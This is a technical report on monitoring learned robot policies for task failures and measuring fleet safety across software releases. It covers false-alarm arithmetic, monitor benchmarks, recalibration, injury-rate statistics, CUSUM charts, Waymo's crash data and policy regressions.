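The robots in the invented fleet each do 60 tasks a day, for a total of 300,000. If nearly all of those tasks succeed, a 5 percent false alarm rate produces about 15,000 false alarms a day, or three per robot. If an operator needs two minutes to check each alarm, the fleet would need more than 60 operators working full shifts to review tasks that were going well.

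Even that figure is an average over possible calibrations. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate for any one threshold will usually be between 1.7 and 10 percent, depending on which runs the maker recorded. Robots that share a threshold also share its error, so the fleet could have anywhere from 5,000 to 30,000 false alarms a day.

The rarer failures are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If a fleet performs 300,000 tasks a day and 2 percent fail, a monitor that catches 80 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the successful tasks raises 4,800 correct alarms and 14,700 false ones a day. About three in four alarms are then false, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking closely.

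Lowering the rate to 0.1 percent would reduce the false alarms to about 300 a day, but the higher threshold would miss more failures. A maker can partly avoid this trade-off by using both thresholds. Crossing the lower one slows the robot for a few seconds, which causes little disruption even 15,000 times a day, and only crossing the higher one calls a person.

### What the monitors catch

Agia's 2024 experiments set the pattern for much of the later work. In a simulation of two mobile robots closing a box, comparing plans caught 99 percent of failures and raised no alarm in 94 percent of successful runs. Three other monitors measured how unfamiliar the scene looked. When the boxes had unusual sizes, these monitors raised an alarm in every successful run because they counted an unfamiliar box as a failure.

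The plan comparison was much weaker when the policy failed consistently, for example by confidently placing an object in the wrong spot, and caught only 44 percent of such failures. Agia therefore added a vision-language model to check from video whether the task was progressing. Together they caught 93 percent, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, so it was suitable only for failures that develop slowly.

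In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a monitor called FAIL-Detect using only successful runs, because they considered failures too varied to collect. It learns what the robot's observations normally look like and gives improbable ones a high score. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50 percent. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These averages use the best of several scoring methods for each test, whereas a manufacturer would have to choose one beforehand.

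*SAFE* needs failed runs for training but can monitor tasks it wasn't trained on. On such tasks in simulation, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78 percent of the time. The real-robot test covered 13 tasks on a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task.

Rajaprakash and colleagues kept this design and added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lax. On a real robot, the added data raised this average from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. However, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, because most of those test runs failed, so by this measure the improved monitor was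 still far from useful with π0.

Labelling a whole run as a failure also mislabels its beginning, when the robot was still working normally. Ma and colleagues first trained their monitor on signs in the plans, such as disagreement between plans and unusually small or large movements. People then marked the moment of failure in the 15 percent of training runs about which the monitor was least certain. With π0 on unfamiliar simulated tasks, the monitor gave a moment after the failure began a higher failure score than a normal moment 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the comparable *SAFE* monitor. With OpenVLA, which plans only one step at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare, the new method did slightly worse than *SAFE*.

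The same study found that different policies typically fail in different ways. π0 commonly repeated a failed grasp, π0-FAST swung the robot's arm around, and OpenVLA often stopped moving. A monitor trained to recognise one of these failures may be of little help after the maker switches to another policy.

Alarms are more useful if they come before the bad movement. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one network to score camera images and another to predict the scene after the planned movement, in the compressed form that the first network uses. The monitor then scores the predicted scene as if it had already happened. Liu and colleagues ran it on a real robot with π0.5 and tested older methods on the same recordings, which makes the results easier to compare than figures from separate studies.

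| What the monitor uses | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes | Time per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between plans | 61% | 72% | 55% | 224 ms |
| Distance from successful runs | 65% | 89% | 63% | 77 ms |
| Policy's internal features | 69% | 89% | 68% | 67 ms |
| Pictures and predicted consequences | 71% | 90% | 80% | 81 ms |

The percentages are balanced accuracy, and the times include about 67 milliseconds for the policy itself. The first three rows use Agia's plan comparison, the FAIL-Detect score and a *SAFE* monitor. The new monitor came first on all three tasks, but only narrowly on two. Its alarms were recorded but did not affect what the robot did, so the experiment does not show whether acting on them would have prevented failures.

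Monitors can also score well in simulation just by tracking time, because a failing robot usually keeps trying until time runs out, while a successful one finishes early. Jadhav and colleagues showed that on one set of tasks, a monitor that used only elapsed time would flag every failure at a false alarm rate of 10 percent. When they cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest, it did no better than chance. A monitor that only detects that a task is taking too long may score well on a benchmark and still warn too late to prevent harm.

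### Why the guarantee lapses

The conformal rule compares a new run with the calibration runs, so it is reliable only when both come from the same conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of monitors for two-armed robots, says the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in long deployments because hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change their behaviour. For instance, a slipped camera can raise the scores of all runs, including successful ones.

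Xu and colleagues found that the effect can be large. They gave the towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and the cleaning robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds set under the original conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but an operator would still have had to deal with them. If only one successful task in five raised an alarm, the invented fleet would have about 60,000 false alarms a day.

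Resetting the thresholds with data from the new conditions can fix this, provided that failed runs still score higher than successful ones. They may not after a policy update, because a monitor that reads the policy's internal features was fitted to the old network, and the same feature values may mean something else in the new one.

Jadhav and colleagues tested this on 434 recorded runs of four policies on small SO-101 arms, switching the task and the policy's weights without signalling the change to the monitor. Before the switch, a failed run outscored a successful run of the same task 62 percent of the time on average. After the switch, this fell to 54 percent, close to chance. Changing the threshold cannot fix this because it does not change the order of the scores. The task and the weights always changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. With π0, the monitor was no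 worse after the switch, but it had reached only 58 percent beforehand.

### The cost of recalibration

Collecting new thresholds takes little robot time if successful runs are easy to get. A robot that does 60 tasks in an eight-hour day needs about 13 hours for 99 of them. Doing this for all 234 configurations of the invented fleet takes about 3,100 of its 120 million robot hours over twelve years. A 0.1 percent rate takes ten times as long, which is still a small share of the total. It is harder to make those runs resemble work in hundreds of different buildings and to have someone check that each one succeeded.

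Retraining the score takes more robot time because it requires failures. If the new policy fails in 2 percent of its attempts, collecting 30 failures takes about 1,500 attempts, or 200 robot hours, for a single task. Simulation can supply some of these failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a monitor in simulation, calibrated it on real runs and got better results than they did with only a small set of real runs. They acknowledge that their altered scenes don't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in other ways.

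The monitor can instead keep learning in service. Jadhav and colleagues leave most of the network fixed and refit only its last layer after each task, using the outcome. Refitting made no difference in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one 71 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the unchanged monitor. Each check took about 2 milliseconds on a small on-board computer. On the original task, where nothing had changed, the learning monitor was less accurate, averaging 56 percent against 62 percent for the unchanged one.

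Their threshold *τ* also moves, but only after successful tasks, since only those can produce a false alarm:

*τ* ← *τ* + 0.05 × (*f* − *a*)

Here *f* is 1 if the task raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. Each false alarm raises the threshold a little, and each success without an alarm lowers it slightly. After *N* successes, the overall false alarm rate is within 21/*N* of the target however conditions have changed, or within about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes. A robot in the invented fleet needs 17 working days to complete that many, which is more than a third of the eight-week release period. The bound also applies to the average over the whole period, so the rate can be further from the target for part of it. When lighting and objects changed together in simulation, between 19 and 37 percent of successful tasks raised an alarm, against a target of 10 percent.

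### Blind spots that policy and monitor share

A monitor built on the policy's own features may fail when the policy does. If glossy black film makes a box look like a gap between two others, the policy may reach for the wrong place with high confidence. Its successive plans would agree and its features would look much as they do in a successful run, so none of these signals would indicate a problem.

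The 44 percent in Agia's test directly supports this objection, at least for monitors that compare plans. The evidence is mixed for monitors that use internal features. When Liu and colleagues plotted the features of OpenVLA, successful and failed runs overlapped heavily. A *SAFE* monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 69 percent on that policy, while their own monitor reached 77 percent. With π0 on the same tasks, both monitors reached about 87 percent. Policies evidently differ in how many usable signs of failure their features contain, so a maker has to test each one.

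One remedy is to judge the scene with a separate network, as Liu and colleagues do. This network does not depend on the policy's features, but it uses the same cameras, so a clouded lens or a reflective wrapper can mislead both networks. Other sensors are more independent. If the gripper closes to pick up a box and the wrist force sensor registers no extra weight, the robot has missed the box, even if the camera images suggest otherwise.

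In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the camera images with the joint angles and recent commands. If the arm has moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably out of date. In simulation, their program detected a frozen camera feed and ended the task safely in every trial.

A second monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. It can also add false alarms. Two independent monitors that each falsely flag 5 percent of successful tasks would together interrupt almost 10 percent of them.

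Safety functions such as the laser scanner avoid the objection in another way, because they don't judge the policy at all. A monitor cannot replace them. In the invented fleet, with 2 percent of tasks failing and one failure in five going unnoticed, the monitor misses about 30,000 failures per million hours of work. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure of a safety function per million hours. Most missed task failures hurt nobody, so the two figures measure different things, but the gap is far too wide for the monitor to serve as a substitute. Its proper use is to catch hazards that the scanner cannot detect, such as the heavy box left on the edge of a shelf.

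### Responding to an alarm

An alarm helps only if it leaves time to act. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in the 10 milliseconds that Liu and colleagues' image-judging network takes, and 21 metres in the 14 seconds that Agia's vision-language model took. The robot then needs further distance to brake.

Yu and colleagues' program chooses its response based on the evidence. It can let the robot continue, damp its movements, have it execute less of its plan before taking new pictures, hold it still, or end the task. It can also repair the input, for example by reconstructing a covered part of the picture. Across 40 simulated tasks with π0, this raised the success rate from 49 to 90 percent when the picture was partly covered, and from 76 to 86 percent when pictures were delayed. The program does not attempt a repair when the picture is frozen, because it then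 has no fresh information to check the result against.

Ending a task safely is harder on a real machine than in those simulations. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, braking under control before cutting the power, and stopping with the motors still powered. A two-legged robot needs the third kind so that it can stay upright or lower itself to the floor. A vacuum gripper can drop its load when the pump stops. An arm that is pressing someone's hand against a shelf should yield or back away, because locking in place would keep the person trapped. A mobile robot can also cause harm if it stops where it blocks a fire exit or the path of a forklift truck.

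The maker therefore has to work out a safe response for each situation in advance. A robot carrying the box to the cart could slow down, lower the box onto the nearest clear surface and only then stop. The suspect policy should not control this movement. A simple programmed routine can do it using joint angles and the scanner, with the safety functions still active. If the robot cannot tell whether the surface is clear, it should probably hold the box still and call someone.

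Moving again after an incident can be worse than staying stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a collision, and dragged her about six metres because its software had not detected that she was underneath.

When a robot stops or a person takes over after an alarm, nobody finds out whether the task would have failed. Jadhav and colleagues list this as a problem for any monitor that learns from outcomes. To learn some of these outcomes, a maker could let robots continue after a small random share of alarms in harmless situations, such as when the gripper is empty and nobody is nearby. Without such a sample, a drop in failures after a new monitor is installed could mean that the monitor is preventing failures,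 or only that it is interrupting more tasks before they finish.

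## Measuring the safety of a whole fleet

To find out whether its fleet injures people more often than its target allows, a maker has to count events across thousands of robots for months. Serious injuries are so rare that even with 5,000 robots, the maker needs years of data to show that the fleet meets the target, and it replaces the robots' software many times in that period. Makers therefore also count milder events and use evidence from before the latest software change, though both methods rely on assumptions that can be wrong.

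### From events to a rate

A rate is a number of events *k* divided by the exposure *T*, the hours, miles or encounters over which someone counted them:

*r* = *k* / *T*

If the revision A robots make 31 hard stops in 310,000 hours, their rate is one per 10,000 hours. The measure of exposure can change this rate a great deal. A robot on its charger can hardly hurt anyone, so a maker that counts charging time as work gets a lower rate without making its robots safer. For injuries from contact, encounters with people would be a better denominator than hours, but the robots would then need a reliable way to count encounters.

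Events also need to be counted in a fixed unit. Waymo, which publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the public's crashes per mile therefore makes the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

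### How little a quiet period shows

Suppose that injuries occur independently of one another at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The number of injuries in *n* hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none at all is e^(−*λn*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a quiet period would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

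Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound down to the invented fleet's target of one serious injury per 10 million hours, all 5,000 robots must work for three years, or *n* = 30 million hours, without a serious injury. A fleet that exactly meets the target has only a 5 percent chance of going that long without one, and even a fleet twice as safe has only a 22 percent chance. If one injury occurs during the period, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

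A release is in service for only eight weeks, during which the fleet operates for 1.54 million hours. If nobody is hurt in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 20 per 10 million hours, which is 20 times the target. For revision A alone, the bound is almost 100 times the target. The next table shows how often a bad release would complete its eight weeks without a serious injury.

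| True injury rate | Injuries expected in eight weeks | Chance of none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On target | 0.15 | 86% |
| Twice the target | 0.31 | 73% |
| 10 times the target | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 times the target | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |

Injury counts therefore reveal a disastrous release quickly, but they can hardly distinguish a good release from one twice as dangerous. The same arithmetic limits tests before release, which cover far fewer hours.

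Road deaths are rarer still, with American drivers having about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. Strigini (2021) converts this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour.

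### Warning events

A maker can learn faster from events that happen more often than injuries, such as hard stops, light contacts and people coming inside the scanner's stopping zone. Safety researchers call these events leading indicators, and they call injuries and accidents lagging indicators. Suppose the robots in the invented example have one such event per 10,000 hours, or 1,000 for every serious injury that the target allows. The whole fleet then has about 154 during a release, enough to estimate the rate to within about 16 percent. Revision A has about 31, enough to estimate its rate to within 35 percent.

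Counting warnings such as hard stops helps only if they rise and fall with injuries, and a new policy can change that relationship. If it brakes earlier and harder, hard stops become more frequent while injuries may become rarer. If it fails to recognise a crouching person, it doesn't brake for them, so hard stops become less frequent as the danger grows. The maker can reduce the risk of being misled by recording events with equipment that no release alters, such as the laser scanner and an accelerometer. It can also check whether the same kind of warning came before each injury.

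UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, links such counts to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a machine is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in that argument. For example, the safety case for the invented robots includes the claim that they stop within 1.05 metres. The maker can log the distance of every scanner stop and allow no more than one in 10,000 to exceed that limit. If more do, the claim is false, and the maker has to correct the robots or the argument even if nobody has been hurt. Because each indicator tests a claim, a hazard that nobody thought of when writing the safety case has no indicator.

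### A CUSUM chart for revision A

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects a lasting rise in a count by adding up small excesses week after week. Revision A works about 38,500 hours a week, so at one warning event per 10,000 hours it should have 3.85 a week. The maker wants to know quickly if a new release doubles this to 7.69. Each week it takes the count *x* and updates a running sum *S*:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

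The reference value *k* lies between the two rates. For Poisson counts, the best *k* is the difference between the rates divided by the difference between their logarithms, which here is 3.85 / ln 2 = 5.55. While the old rate holds, *x* is usually below *k* and the sum keeps returning to zero. After a doubling, the sum climbs by about 2.1 a week.

When the sum reaches an alarm limit of 8, the counts since it last left zero are 256 (2⁸) times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one. False alarms on this chart therefore come, on average, at least 256 weeks (nearly five years) apart. In the invented counts below, the new release arrives at the start of week 5.

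| Week | Warning events | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 7 | 3.90 |
| 7 | 9 | 7.35 |
| 8 | 6 | 7.80 |
| 9 | 9 | 11.25 (alarm) |

No single week here is alarming, since even at the old rate revision A would have a week with nine or more events about once a year. The sum passes 8 because high weeks follow one another. On average, the chart signals about four and a half weeks after a doubling, while the faulty release is still in service. If serious injuries had doubled too, revision A would have about a 3 percent chance of having one in that time.

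The chart needs a correct starting rate, because a dangerous release looks normal if the maker calculates that rate from a period that was already bad. The method also assumes that events occur independently. If a pallet blocks an aisle and 15 robots brake for it in one afternoon, the chart raises an alarm at once, so the maker should count the pallet as one event and record the number of robots separately.

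### Splitting the counts

Suppose the maker had used one chart for all three revisions. The whole fleet has 19.2 warning events a week, and a doubling on revision A alone raises this to 23.1. A chart designed to detect a doubling across the fleet has a reference value of 27.7, so its sum would keep falling back to zero while the 1,000 revision A robots produced warnings at twice their old rate. If the maker instead tuned the chart to a 20 percent rise, with the same protection against false alarms, it would take about 15 weeks on average to detect the change, and the next release would be in service by then.

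Sites need separate counts because a change in the mix of sites can hide a change in safety. Suppose a fleet's robots have 0.5 warning events per 10,000 hours in quiet buildings and 2 in busy ones, and spend two thirds of their hours in quiet buildings. The fleet's average is then 1. A new release raises both rates by 20 percent, to 0.6 and 2.4, while new customers bring the share of quiet hours to 80 percent. The average falls to 0.96, so the fleet looks slightly safer even though the robots have become more dangerous in every building. Waymo's human benchmarks show a real difference between places, with drivers in San Francisco in injury crashes more than three times as often per mile as drivers in Phoenix.

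Splitting the data leaves fewer events in each group. If revision A works at 100 sites, each site has about one warning event in three releases, which is too few to chart. The maker has to group similar sites, for instance by how many people walk through them. More charts also mean more false alarms. Three revisions and ten kinds of site make 30 charts, which together could raise up to six false alarms a year.

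### Carrying evidence from one release to the next

Bayesian inference lets an assessor use what the maker knew before the robots started work, which the rule of three leaves out. The assessor describes what is known about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with each failure or failure-free hour. A whole distribution is hard to justify, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, uses a cautious variant called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

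*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how prior confidence reduces the amount of safe operation needed. If assessors are already 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than the target, they need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95 percent confident that it meets the target. On the same terms, the invented fleet would need about 7.5 million hours without a serious injury instead of 30 million. That would still take nine months and span about five releases. The maker would also have to be 90 percent sure beforehand that its robots seriously injure someone only once in a billion hours, so most of the final 95 percent confidence would come from what it believed before the fleet started operating.

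The three researchers therefore ask an easier question, namely how likely a mishap is over a limited further period. In a simple version, the maker believes with probability *p* that a release has introduced no new dangerous fault. If there is one, it causes mishaps at an unknown rate *q*. After *n* quiet hours, the probability of a mishap from it in the next *m* hours is

*R* = (1 − *p*)(e^(−*qn*) − e^(−*q*(*n*+*m*))) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*qn*))

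Because *q* is unknown, the maker uses the value that makes *R* largest. A frequent fault would already have appeared, and a very rare one would probably not occur in the time left, so the worst case lies in between. With *p* at 90 percent, the risk over a full eight-week release is at most 10 percent at the start. After one quiet week, the risk over the remaining seven is at most 6.7 percent, and after four quiet weeks, the risk over the remaining four is at most 2.6 percent. Early quiet operation thus justifies a limited amount of further operation, which a growing fleet uses up in less time.

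The conclusion depends on the 90 percent figure, so the maker needs a reason for it, such as the record of its earlier releases. A large change to the policy may make that record irrelevant. Even a small doubt about a safety argument can greatly raise the estimated risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), an argument supports a mishap probability of one in 10 million but has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the true probability would be one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

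In practice, assessors often either count all the evidence from before a change or discard it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) show how to give it partial weight, using a car that has driven safely in winter and now drives in summer. They want to support the claim that the car's probability of failure per traffic scenario is at most one in 1,000 in summer. They assume 90 percent confidence that this probability is no higher in summer than in winter, and 80 percent confidence, for each season separately, that it is at most one in 10,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that minimum to about 89.9 percent, as much as roughly 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would.

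Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the 10 percent chance that summer is worse. The method also assumes that the software stays fixed, and the researchers leave updates to future work. Weather records can support the belief that a new season is no worse than the last. To support the same belief about a new policy, the maker would need comparative tests, and a policy that improves on average can still fail at something its predecessor did correctly. The invented fleet's maker can reuse old operating hours with much more confidence for claims about the scanner and brakes, which a release does not change, than for claims about the policy.

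### Failures that strike many machines at once

These formulas all assume that robots fail independently of one another. A common-cause failure, in which a single event disables many machines, breaks that assumption. The two relays described earlier would both fail once in a million times if their failures were independent, but about once in 50,000 if 2 percent of their failures had a shared cause, such as damp in the cabinet.

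During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, waiting driverless Waymo cars added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's filing (2026) to California's utilities commission, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble in the first hours, but a surge in their requests for confirmation began at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

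The filing counts 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and left a car unable to continue without help. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but there were fewer cars than that in the area. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Still, SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

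KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That can be enough when cars need help at different times. Suppose each of the 5,000 invented robots needs a person for two minutes in an eight-hour day. On average, 21 robots need help at any moment. If their problems are independent, the number rarely exceeds 35, so with 35 operators robots would hardly ever wait. If a faulty map makes all 5,000 call at once, the last robot waits almost five hours. The problem is worse if the waiting robots block one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car as independent has difficulty clearing such a jam.

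Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that a region has lost power. Both measures address only power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after a storm because several cars could not get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

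Adding robots in a city does not help a maker learn how often events such as large power cuts affect all of them at once. If a city has a large power cut once in three years on average, there is a 95 percent chance of none during an eight-week release, whether the fleet there has five robots or 5,000. The maker should measure exposure to these events in years of operation per city. By the rule of three, three years without such an event in one city show only, with 95 percent confidence, that it happens less than about once a year. For these hazards, the maker has to list what its robots share, such as maps, networks, remote staff and policy weights, and rehearse the loss of each.

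### What operators must report

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The system must have been in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes its rules:

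| Crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

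A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking contributed to a crash between two others. The five days for filing a report start when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not verified what it heard. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo reported minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the company told the agency the same day and filed the formal report on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened an investigation.

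The order collects crash reports but not the total distance driven. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to leave it unchanged rather than add total mileage or near misses, partly because of the work this would cause companies. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies, and can ask for mileage when it investigates. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, has criticised the current version for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that report too few crashes. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

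The order does not require reports of stops like those in the power cut unless there is a crash, and it does not cover robots inside warehouses. American employers must report deaths and hospital admissions from work accidents in warehouses to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, but here too they do not have to report how many hours the robots ran.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate rates from its crash reports. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

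| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files under the order, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for all injuries, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

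The serious-crash figures imply about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The uncertainty is wide with so few crashes, but even the upper end of a 95 percent interval for Waymo, about nine crashes, would be a reduction of about 85 percent. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, against 169 expected, and they make up almost half of its total.

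The company does the comparison itself, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download. Its benchmark is the average of all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day. The real advantage may therefore be smaller than the measured one, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

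A more serious limit for a fleet with frequent updates is that Waymo pools the data from all its releases. It does this because smaller groups would have too few crashes for firm conclusions, and it relies on a separate process to approve each new release. At three serious crashes in 271 million miles, a release that drove 30 million miles would have a third of a serious crash on average. A release five times as dangerous as the average would still have a 19 percent chance of having no serious crashes over that distance. Waymo also says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

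Other critics object to what the comparison leaves out. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports further surprises as the company expands. The results from five areas may not hold in a new city.

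The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo had driven few miles on them. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had issued the order after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). None of the eleven incidents behind that month's freeway recall involved a collision, so they would not have changed the crash rates even if the comparison had included freeways.

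## What a new policy can break, and how it is tested before release

Waymo can pool the crashes of all its releases only because it approves each new release through a separate process. Every maker needs such a process, since a fleet's safety record comes mostly from policies no longer in use. Tests before release have to find regressions, meaning things the old release did correctly and the new one does wrong. Retraining a learned policy for one task can change how the robot performs any other. A few hundred real attempts can reveal a large regression, but small ones take thousands, and ordinary task trials can hardly detect a rise in rare dangerous errors.

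### Why one correction can change every behaviour

Suppose the robots in a fleet drive too fast past a doorway. In a hand-written program, an engineer can lower the speed limit for that spot, and only code that uses that limit can behave differently. To correct a learned policy, the maker has to train it on recordings of slower driving. This adjusts weights that the robot also uses to grasp boxes and follow instructions, so those behaviors may change too.

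Each training step on a new task changes the weights *θ* a little:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* *g*₂

Here *g*₂ is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the new task rises fastest, and *η* is a small step size. The error *E*₁ on an old task, whose own gradient is *g*₁, then changes by about

Δ*E*₁ ≈ −*η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

Performance on the old task improves too if the two gradients point in similar directions, and gets worse if they point in opposite directions. Training on the new task alone never calculates *g*₁, the old task's gradient, so the engineer sees the error on the new task fall but not the damage to the old one.

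Training figures can be misleading even for the new task. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning the policy OpenVLA for a UR5 arm. The training error quickly fell to zero and the predicted movements reached 100 percent accuracy, but the fine-tuned policy responded only weakly to the camera images. Its outputs also changed markedly on examples that the original policy had handled as expected.

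### Counting what a release breaks

Average success can rise while a policy gets worse in particular situations. Suppose the maker of the invented fleet gives the old and the new policy the same 1,000 test cases, each with its own robot, objects, layout and instruction:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy succeeds | 940 | 20 |
| Old policy fails | 30 | 10 |

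Success rises from 96 to 97 percent because the new policy corrects 30 old failures, but it also fails in 20 cases that the old policy handled. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such a case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

NFR = *F* / *N*

where *F* is the number of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and *N* is the number of all cases. Here it is 20 / 1,000, or 2 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. In the example it is 20 / 30, so two thirds of the failures after the update are new to the customers.

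Negative flips occur even when no change is intended. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3 percent of images, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If half of these differences favour each network, replacing one with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2 percent and no gain in accuracy. With a smaller network, adding a training penalty for departing from the old model's output reduced the rate from 6.4 to 2.4 percent, while overall error stayed at about 30 percent. The penalty was weighted towards images that the old model got right.

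Negative flips are harder to count for robots because the same policy can succeed at a case once and fail at it the next time. If a policy had a 96 percent chance of success in every case, comparing it with itself would give a negative flip rate of 0.96 × 0.04, or 3.8 percent, which is more than in the example above. The maker therefore has to repeat each case several times under both policies. A drop from ten successes in ten attempts to five is probably a real regression, but a drop to nine may be chance.

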